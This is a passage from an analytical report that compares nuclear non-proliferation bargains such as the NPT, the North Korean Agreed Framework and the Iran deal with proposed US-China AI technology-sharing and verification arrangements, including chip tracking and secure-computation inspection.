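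Dane Swango rejects this reading in a 2014 study. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of assistance was essential to persuading the states that had to give up weapons. They quote Swango's own observation that these states said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return.

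Both claims may be true, since Swango describes what Washington had committed to do and Stafford and Trager describe what persuaded the others to sign. But Swango's point undermines the comparison with Stafford and Trager's model, in which a laggard that does not comply loses the leader's technology. In 1968, a country could stay outside the treaty and still receive help. India did so, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

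The treaty came to resemble the model more closely after that explosion. Gibbons (2020), whom Stafford and Trager quote, found that most major suppliers then made joining non-proliferation agreements a condition of their assistance, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join. The suppliers have not applied the condition consistently. In 2008, they exempted India, which still had not joined the treaty.

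Article IV also gives members no clear test of whether the leaders are complying, because it sets no quantities or dates. A state that receives little cannot easily say that anyone has broken a promise, whereas a fixed schedule would make a missing delivery obvious. Non-nuclear states have complained about export controls for decades, but only one has left the treaty.

The treaty also differs from the model because the leaders already had nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simpler case in which the leader makes the decisive discovery immediately. But it changes the laggard's threat, because a state that built a bomb in 1970 could only join the nuclear powers, not win the race and exclude them. Unlike a bargain between two rivals, the treaty also let non-nuclear members benefit from one another's promises, since each had less need for a bomb if its neighbours promised not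 to build one.

### What treaty inspectors missed

For the treaty's first two decades, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that countries kept their declared nuclear material in civilian use. Iraq passed these inspections while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site the inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

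Even with these weaknesses, the treaty's record looks strong. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), more than 190 countries have signed and only North Korea has withdrawn. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and accounting rules. Stafford and Trager add that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. These totals do not show how many members would have built weapons without the treaty.

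### Statistical studies of assistance and membership

Researchers have used data on many countries over several decades to test whether nuclear assistance makes a weapons programme more likely and whether treaty membership makes one less likely.

The main studies suggest that nuclear assistance increases proliferation. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used new data on sensitive transfers, meaning help with weapons design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. He found that these transfers are an important determinant of which states get nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists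 or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Stafford and Trager cite a similar result from Brown and Kaplow (2014), who studied technical assistance through the IAEA.

If these correlations are causal, they contradict the sharing model's assumption that transfers do not speed up the laggard's research. Fuhrmann's results suggest that civilian nuclear help can make it easier to build nuclear weapons, and that the states most tempted to do so are the insecure ones whose restraint is hardest to obtain.

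Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that two political effects offset the technical one. A country with a nuclear energy programme attracts more scrutiny, so others are more likely to discover secret weapons work. It also has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on foreign fuel and equipment. Both effects would help sustain a technology-sharing bargain, because the transfers would make cheating easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

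Studies disagree about whether treaty membership makes countries less likely to proliferate. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a count of 13 studies, six of which found that it does. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The disagreement is partly due to limited data. Governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when those programmes began and ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that recoding one or two cases can change a result.

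A more serious difficulty is the selection problem, which arises because countries choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 10 want them. The 90 join the treaty because they give up nothing they want, and the 10 stay out. If five of the 10 then build a bomb, the rate of proliferation is 50 per cent outside the treaty and zero inside it, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

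Membership in the treaty is even harder to interpret in practice, because all members have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb. CSIS distinguishes countries that never wanted nuclear weapons from those that did but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology or fear of isolation. In other countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it but thought leaving would attract too much attention.

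To reduce the effect of other differences between members and non-members, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared similar countries inside and outside it. They put the probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times as high. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far. The matching cannot account for differences that researchers can't measure, such as a government's secret wish for a bomb, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that these would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

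Selection also affects the studies of assistance, because a government that wants a weapon has an additional reason to request reactors and training. Assistance and weapons programmes would therefore tend to occur together even if the assistance had no effect. The findings on assistance and treaty membership are also compatible. Stafford and Trager note that one of the studies linking assistance to weapons programmes also finds that membership makes them less likely. A leader deciding whether to offer a sharing bargain would need to know the combined effect, by comparing a member that receives assistance with the same country outside the treaty without it. Separate estimates of the two effects do not provide this comparison, since the assistance may be the reason the country joined.

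### North Korea and the reactors that arrived too late

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. In 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had probably done so several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

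In 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered an air strike on the site but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. It signed the Agreed Framework that October.

North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and to stop building two larger reactors that could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. In return, the United States promised to arrange for an international group to build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors are less convenient for making weapons material. Until the first of them was finished, North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

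The agreement divided the exchange into stages so that neither side had to trust the other completely. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze from the beginning, but North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. It would receive the key nuclear components only after that accounting, and the spent fuel would remain in the country until those components began to arrive. North Korea therefore kept its ability to resume its program, much as the laggard does in the sharing model, and the leader held back the most valuable part of its delivery.

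Deliveries soon fell behind. The parties argued over the use of a South Korean reactor design, the US Congress was slow to fund the oil, and a North Korean submarine that ran aground in South Korea in 1996 interrupted the work. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, only months before the target year for completion. North Korea, the laggard, could see the delay but could not easily tell whether the leader was unwilling or unable to go faster. A missed delivery on Stafford and Trager's fixed schedule creates the same problem.

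The framework survived one false alarm. In 1998, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea demanded compensation for access and then allowed a visit in May 1999, around the time the United States provided more food aid. The American team found an empty tunnel. The two governments could resolve the suspicion because a visit was enough to test it and neither had to act immediately.

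The next suspicion, about uranium enrichment, was harder to settle. By the summer of 2002, American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was buying materials for a large enrichment programme, which would give it a second route to a bomb, outside the plants inspectors were watching at Yongbyon. The framework committed North Korea to implementing an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. When American officials raised the evidence in Pyongyang in October, they understood North Korean officials to admit the programme, which North Korea later denied.

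In November, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December, North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, restarted the reactor by the end of February and then reprocessed the stored fuel rods. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The collapse shows both the strength and the weakness of partial monitoring. Inspectors could confirm that the plutonium plants stayed shut for eight years, and their expulsion gave immediate warning that the freeze was over. But they could not monitor the enrichment effort in the same way. Even American officials became less certain about it, and in 2007 an intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme had continued. In 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist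 Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The suspicion had been broadly right, although the extent of the programme in 2002 remains uncertain.

The episode also gives some evidence of how quickly a laggard can resume its programme. North Korea restarted the small reactor in about two months, partly because the framework had left it intact. The two larger reactors had decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. A country that freezes its programme may therefore still be able to restart it quickly but lose the ability to expand it.

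The resumption brought the United States back to negotiations. In February 2007, four months after the test, North Korea accepted a new agreement to disable its Yongbyon plants in exchange for up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next year, but the parties could not agree on how to verify its declaration. North Korea expelled inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second weapon in May.

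### Iran and the deal that the leader left

The 2015 agreement between Iran, six powers and the European Union exchanged nuclear restrictions mainly for sanctions relief. It also provided for technical cooperation, including help redesigning a reactor to produce less plutonium. In the sharing model's terms, it was closer to a cash deal than to a technology transfer.

Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. For 15 years, it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms in a common chemical form. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The American negotiators set out to lengthen this to a year, in effect to allow time to respond. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily, and they also monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, because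 a secret plant would need a supply of centrifuges and uranium.

Iran kept to the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed this. In May 2018, President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States and began to restore sanctions. He objected that the limits expired and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and regional activities. Monitoring could not have prevented this open violation, because the United States no longer wanted the exchange that its previous government had made.

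Iran waited a year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. It then began to exceed the limits in stages, saying it would reverse each step if it received the promised economic benefits.

| Date | Iran's step | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on stockpile and enrichment level | The United States had ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil in May |
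| January 2020 | Stopped observing the limits on centrifuges | The United States had killed General Qassem Soleimani two days earlier |
| January 2021 | Enriched uranium to 20 per cent | Attackers had killed a leading nuclear scientist in November, and Iran blamed Israel |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections | The United States had not lifted sanctions by a deadline in Iranian law |
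| April 2021 | Enriched uranium to 60 per cent | Sabotage had damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz |

This was a graduated punishment rather than a grim trigger. It gave the United States several chances to return, and negotiations to restore the deal began in 2021 but stalled the next year. Iran's response also made a return to the old terms less valuable, because even if Iran shipped its uranium abroad or diluted it, it would still know how to build and operate better centrifuges.

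New talks began in April 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The finding did not establish that Iran was building a weapon. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before a planned sixth round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026) gives this order of events. The Iranian news site Tabnak published it in Persian and presents it as a confidential report by the IAEA's director general.

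### What the attacks did to monitoring

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA withdrew its staff at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed to a new inspection arrangement in Cairo in September but cancelled it in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution.

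A second, larger war began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Heavy fighting subsided in April. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that a memorandum of understanding ended the war in June, whereas Bloomberg's November report describes the conflict as ongoing. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) notes.

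The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on 13 November that the agency could not locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. By the agency's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb, the first quantity would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the other facilities. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but it did not find that Iran had done so.

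The Arms Control Association also points to Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store much of this uranium in tunnels. In its November report, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance and asked for design information about an enrichment plant in the same complex. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked.

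Iran now cites the attacks as its reason for refusing inspectors access. Its mission in Vienna claimed on 18 November that inspectors' information could help an enemy choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Around the start of December, Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, demanded that the IAEA condemn the attacks before asking for inspections. The editorial argues that openness is Iran's best protection and that the unexplained stockpile prompted the strikes. But the inspected plants were among those bombed, so Iran's fear is not obviously a pretext. A laggard that expects an attack may lose more from revealing its sites than from being suspected of hiding them.

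The United States and Iran did not seem close to a new bargain in late 2026. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the June memorandum, to concentrate on domestic matters. On the same day, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a debate on leaving the NPT. Iran's foreign ministry later replied that Iran had not decided to leave and still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

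### When the leader can attack instead of racing

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader whose rival resumes research can only race against it. In practice, governments can also attack the rival's programme. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* mentions more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and notes that many of the targeted programmes were peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

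A rough extension of the worked example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the leader can attack and permanently end the laggard's research. With no competitor, the leader expects a payoff of 72.2, compared with 37.2 under the bargain. It also keeps the unit, worth 9, that it would have handed over. So the leader prefers to withhold the unit and attack unless the attack costs it more than 72.2 + 9 − 37.2 = 44. If the attack has only a one-in-four chance of success and a race follows failure, the leader still prefers to withhold and attack at any cost below about 10.

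The laggard's threat to resume thus holds the leader to its promise only if using force would seriously hurt the leader or fail. In 1994, North Korea could threaten Seoul, and the United States bargained. Iran's ability to retaliate did not deter the attacks of 2025 and 2026, although closing the strait proved costly. Vance blamed the war and its effect on consumer prices for his party's losses in the November midterm elections. A leader can also underestimate how much force will hurt it, and so break a bargain it would have done better to keep.

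Force may not solve the leader's problem either. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret and on a larger scale. The attacks on Iran damaged its known plants, but 17 months later inspectors could not say where its uranium was. In terms of the monitoring models, an attack sets the programme back but lowers the chance of detecting what remains. The leader may then have to attack again on weaker evidence.

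Volpe's work on nuclear bargaining helps explain when a laggard's capability brings concessions and when it brings danger. He argues that moderate capability gives a state the most leverage, because others must believe both its threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop if it gets what it wants. They won't take the threat seriously if the state has too little capability, and they won't trust the promise if it has so much that it could finish the weapon quickly or in secret after collecting its reward.

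Volpe's result resembles the Goldilocks effect, but the upper limit has a different cause. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard close to the leader would rather race than accept the bargain, whereas Volpe argues that a state close to a bomb might want a deal and still fail to convince anyone that it is sincere. Better inspection could therefore make Volpe's kind of bargain work for states closer to a bomb, but it would not persuade a laggard that preferred to race.

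Iran's history fits the argument fairly well. In 2015 it was a few months from having enough material for a bomb, and it obtained sanctions relief by agreeing to lengthen that time and accept close inspection. By 2025 it had uranium enriched to 60 per cent and inspectors had lost track of its centrifuge production, so its capability was more alarming and its assurances were less believable. North Korea fits less well. In 2003 it was at least as close to a bomb and had expelled all its inspectors, yet nobody attacked it. Its ability to retaliate seems to have mattered more than how far its programme had advanced.

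### What so few cases can establish

The Agreed Framework and the Iran deal both collapsed, but two failures are weak evidence of how often such agreements fail. If each had an even chance of lasting, both would fail one time in four. The sample is also skewed, because governments negotiate elaborate agreements with states they already suspect. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s under American pressure, without a treaty of this kind. Counting only the formal deals probably makes restraint look more fragile than it is.

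A few cases can disprove a general claim better than they can measure a rate. The Iran deal shows that good monitoring is not enough to preserve an agreement, because inspectors could see that Iran was complying and the United States left anyway. North Korea and Iran both show that a laggard may carry out its threat to resume its program without recovering the original bargain. North Korea got the bomb and a later agreement that was shorter-lived than the first, while Iran went through several rounds of negotiation and two wars without restoring the deal.

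Changes of government complicate comparison with the models, which give each state fixed preferences. The Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework, and the Bush administration stopped the oil shipments promised under it. The Trump administration left the Iran deal that the Obama administration had signed. A laggard that expects the leader's preferences to change at an election should put less weight on promised deliveries, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

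In all these cases, the United States had already had nuclear weapons for decades. A successful breakout would have made North Korea or Iran harder to attack or coerce, but neither could have overtaken the United States and shut it out of the technology. The record therefore includes no bargain in which both sides were still racing towards the decisive technology and the one behind could have reached it first.

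## What can be observed of AI research today

Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges. AI research also has a physical side, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres with large power supplies. But a discovery may be only a better training method, which researchers can test on far fewer chips and store in a file. The steps that the models of the bargain treat separately therefore differ greatly in visibility.

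| Step in the models | What outsiders can see in AI | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | Data centres, power supplies, purchases of chips | What the chips are computing, and small experiments |
| Discoveries | Published research | Unpublished algorithms and unreleased models |
| Use of new technology | Released models, which anyone can test | Use inside a laboratory or a government agency |
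| Technology handed over | What arrives | Whether the sender kept back something better |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. (Trager also co-wrote *The IAEA Solution*.) They think that, without a rival's help, a state can learn the broad shape of the rival's AI activity, including its investments in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of what the rival computes.

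This only partly fits Stafford and Trager's assumption that the leader would notice if the laggard made extensive use of knowledge it had not been given. The leader would plausibly notice a commercial product, but the laggard could use an unreleased model internally, for instance to speed up research, without revealing it. Hidden Discoveries is closer to the facts, since a laggard cannot see a leader's unpublished algorithms. Rivals in AI would face both hidden use by the laggard and hidden discoveries by the leader.

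### Methods of verification

Most recent work on verification starts with chips, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must check both that a state's declared computing is what the state claims and that the state has no undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, covering chips, devices attached to chips, and people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine many of the same methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

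| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and open sources | Large building and power projects | Available now | What happens inside |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Available now, without the rival's consent | An unknown share of violations |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Violations that employees know about | Could begin with little preparation | Secrets kept by a few loyal people |
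| On-site inspection | The number and location of declared chips | Possible now, if states grant access | Undeclared chips, and what declared chips compute |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip has run, or roughly where it is | Some exist, but need years of work to withstand a determined state | Older or insecure chips |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the state declared | Need development and testing | Chips outside the monitored sites |
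| Power sensors, combined with re-running declared work | Computing that the declarations leave out | Need development and computers both sides trust | Chips outside the monitored sites |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and a state might not even need a large one, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would count existing chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and monitor new chips as factories produce them.

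The inspected state would then have to show what its chips had been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records its work, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the state argues that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a violation. If a country has 1 million chips and inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of their time, the remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to 50,000 chips working continuously, enough for a large secret project. In a country with 10,000 chips, it is equivalent to only 500.

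Chips that inspectors cannot account for become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that needed 8,000 chips when an agreement began would need only 1,000 three years later. An agreement that limited only the number of chips would therefore have to lower its limit regularly. Inspectors might not know how far to lower it, because the laggard, like the leader, could keep its best algorithms secret.

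Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In the worked example of the sharing bargain, a secret programme about 1 per cent as large as the leader's was enough to upset the deal. Such a programme would need 10,000 chips if the leader were using 1 million for its research, which is within the range they cover, but only 1,000 if the leader were using 100,000, and their methods might miss a programme that small.

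Employees could reveal what chip monitoring misses, including small experiments and new algorithms. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It is hard to staff a large project entirely with people who will keep quiet, but the small programmes that chip monitoring misses need fewer people.

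How soon verification could work depends on what the parties want to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing if they began today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this view despite assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and called for further research and testing.

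### Measuring the gap between leader and laggard

The sharing bargain works only when the gap between the parties is within a certain range, so they would need to know how far apart they are. Current estimates of the gap between the United States and China refer to different things. The six-month gap in AI capability in Gan's model of an AI pause is a judgment, not a measurement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips and the technology around them, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both estimates could be right, because a country with worse chips can use more of them, buy foreign ones or find better algorithms.

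Anyone with access to released models can also measure a lag by choosing a test score and counting the months between the release of the leader's first model to reach it and the release of the laggard's. If the leader releases such a model in January and the laggard does so in August, the measured lag is seven months. But if the leader had finished its model the previous October and spent three months testing it, while the laggard released its own as soon as it was ready, the laggard was really ten months behind. If the laggard had also finished early, in March, and kept its model private until August, it was only five months behind.

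The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. A laggard may match the leader at writing software and remain far behind at scientific research, and a developer can train a model to do well on a familiar test. A short lag does not show that the laggard made its own discoveries, because it may have learned from the leader's publications and products.

Under a sharing bargain, the lag between the two sides' released models would become even less informative. The laggard's products would partly reflect when the leader delivered its technology, and a laggard that was cheating would have a strong reason not to release the results. Release dates can help two governments estimate the gap when they negotiate, but they cannot show whether it is shrinking in secret.

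### Why inspection can cost more than it is worth

Better instruments would not help if governments refused to install them. Arming is expensive, yet states sign few arms control treaties. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that proves a state's compliance may also help its rival defeat it in a war.

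Suppose a state gains 10 from an agreement, but its rival will trust the agreement only if inspectors visit six sites. If each visit exposes secrets worth 1, the state loses 6 and the agreement is still worthwhile. If each visit exposes secrets worth 2, the state would lose 12, so it refuses, even though both governments want restraint and neither intends to cheat. Fewer visits would not solve the problem, because the rival would no longer trust the agreement.

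States sometimes limit only what they can verify from a distance. War on the Rocks gives the example of the 1963 negotiations on nuclear testing, which failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres but not small experiments and algorithms. Under a sharing bargain, the laggard would then be free to pursue part of the research that worries the leader most.

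In Gan's game, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a pause impossible from the start. The same would happen if monitoring exposed secrets and losing them hurt each country as much as the cost of the monitoring itself.

Computer science may offer a way to reduce how much a state reveals when a rival checks its research. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how a state could run an agreed test on its private data and give its rival only the result, with proof that it had used the right test and data. This is an advantage over human inspectors, who remember whatever they happen to see. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each party protected its own data.

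Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist attack by a great power. He suggests a stronger arrangement in which a state's hardware would produce a kind of digital seal as it runs computations. The seal would identify the data without revealing them. The state would later bring the data to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. A computer there would check the data against the seal, run the tests and report only whether the state had followed the rules.

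Such a centre could protect the tests as well as the data. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a state that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. But the method works only for computations that have a seal, so it would reveal nothing about a laboratory whose chips the state had never declared.

### *The Manhattan Trap* and the case for treating superintelligence separately

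In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman apply Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI. They also use a later paper by Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. Inspectors need to see less if outsiders can easily distinguish military from civilian uses, and they will come across fewer secrets if the technology is not deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

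Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the same model can serve a bank or an army and many parts of a country may come to rely on it. They are more hopeful about an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). They expect an ASI project to need the very largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and no economy depends on ASI yet because it does not exist.

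Katzke and Futerman think other countries could see the construction of such data centres without inspections, so watching for it would reveal no new secrets. States could further reduce the risk of revealing secrets by keeping the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI. Because an ASI race would be so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to accept a fairly high risk of revealing some sensitive information.

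Their argument depends heavily on the size of the data centres needed to train ASI. They acknowledge in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could train ASI across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing it required. Harack and colleagues make almost exactly these two assumptions in their report, so that the methods they design would still work if both proved true. Large, visible data centres are therefore good evidence that a country has the means to attempt ASI, but weak evidence about whether it is trying.

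A sharing bargain would also make the laggard harder to inspect than a country that had given up advanced AI. In return for restraint, the laggard would receive a steady supply of the leader's technology, and it would need data centres to use it. The more widely it used the technology, the more sensitive information those data centres would hold. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, sharing would make AI more integrated and its forbidden uses harder to distinguish from permitted ones, so the laggard would find it harder to prove that it was complying.

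### A joint laboratory and other sharing proposals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a ban on advanced AI is unrealistic because it would sacrifice enormous civilian benefits. They propose sharing models instead, since a country can copy a finished model at almost no cost. If the leader handed over each new model, its rival could catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. They recognize that a promise to share would not be credible, because a country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

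One proposed solution is for the United States and China to merge two of their best laboratories. The governments would give the joint laboratory enough money and computing power to keep it ahead of every competitor, and it would adapt each new model into an American and a Chinese version. The governments would also split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies.

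Inspectors could check how computing power is divided by counting chips, if both governments gave them access. Verifying that the joint laboratory is the best in the world is harder, and Goldstein and Salib do not describe how inspectors could do it. A secret national programme could start from everything its researchers had learned at the joint laboratory, and a single undisclosed advance would then put it ahead. The proposal therefore removes the leader's reason to withhold a model from its partner in the joint laboratory, but the leader would still have reason to fear a hidden competitor.

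Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, both countries would reach the decisive technology together. This should suit a laggard better than a technology-sharing bargain would, but the leader would have to give up the advantage that such a bargain lets it keep.

A leader could make a smaller concession by offering defensive systems, such as software that repairs weaknesses in computer networks or gives early warning of an epidemic. In return, the laggard would promise to stop its most dangerous research and not to steal the leader's models. The leader would have to verify both promises. The laggard would want to know that the systems worked and contained no hidden means of spying on it. Some defensive systems could also help an attacker, who could exploit the weaknesses that a repair program finds.

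A leader could also offer chips, which could help verify how they are used. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used advanced chips, it could replace some broad export bans with narrower rules. A leader might then supply chips that record their own activity, and the laggard would gain computing power by accepting monitoring. However, the laggard would have to trust hardware its rival designed, and monitoring the supplied chips would not cover any that the laggard made itself.

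Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose a more demanding agreement that offers its parties less. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. It would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. The leader would have to stop too, so the laggard would not be conceding the race. However, the parties would have to verify limits on research that may need few chips.

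Harack and colleagues consider transfers of knowledge and chips about as verifiable as similar deals over older technologies such as nuclear energy. They treat whether shared knowledge is authentic and complete as a separate question from whether the recipient safeguards it. They think the main limit is the sender's fear that the recipient will use the knowledge or chips against it, and they expect better verification to reduce that fear only slightly in the next few years.

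### If shared AI speeds up the laggard's research

That fear is especially reasonable for AI, because a capable model can help with research, including on AI itself. Stafford and Trager assume that shared technology leaves the laggard's research speed unchanged. To see how much this assumption matters in their worked example, suppose that the shared technology raises the laggard's chance of a discovery in each period, while the leader's stays at 40 per cent and both sides still see everything.

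| Increase in the laggard's chance of a discovery | Gaps at which the bargain works |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 5% (from 40 to 42 per cent) | 3 to 6 |
| 10% (from 40 to 44 per cent) | 4 or more |
| 27% or more | None |

These results follow from the same moves and payoffs as before, but they are not Stafford and Trager's. A faster laggard has better prospects in a race, so it accepts the bargain only if it is further behind. The leader has more to fear from a race, so it is willing to share at larger gaps. For rivals two units apart, a speed increase of about 3.5 per cent is enough to make the laggard break the agreement. A leader could therefore start a bargain at a workable gap and then cause it to fail by sharing technology that speeds up the laggard.

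The example starts with both sides equally fast, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction. A real laggard may be slower, and a speed-up might only bring it closer to the leader's pace. But the example also assumes perfect monitoring, and a laggard that could do research faster would gain more from secret research.

The leader could reduce this risk by sharing cures and materials instead of the models that helped discover them, or by letting the laggard use a model that stayed on the leader's computers. The laggard would learn less either way, but its threat to resume racing would also be weaker.

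### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not announced a technology-sharing bargain. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Beijing in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first dialogue took place in September. Later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

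The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

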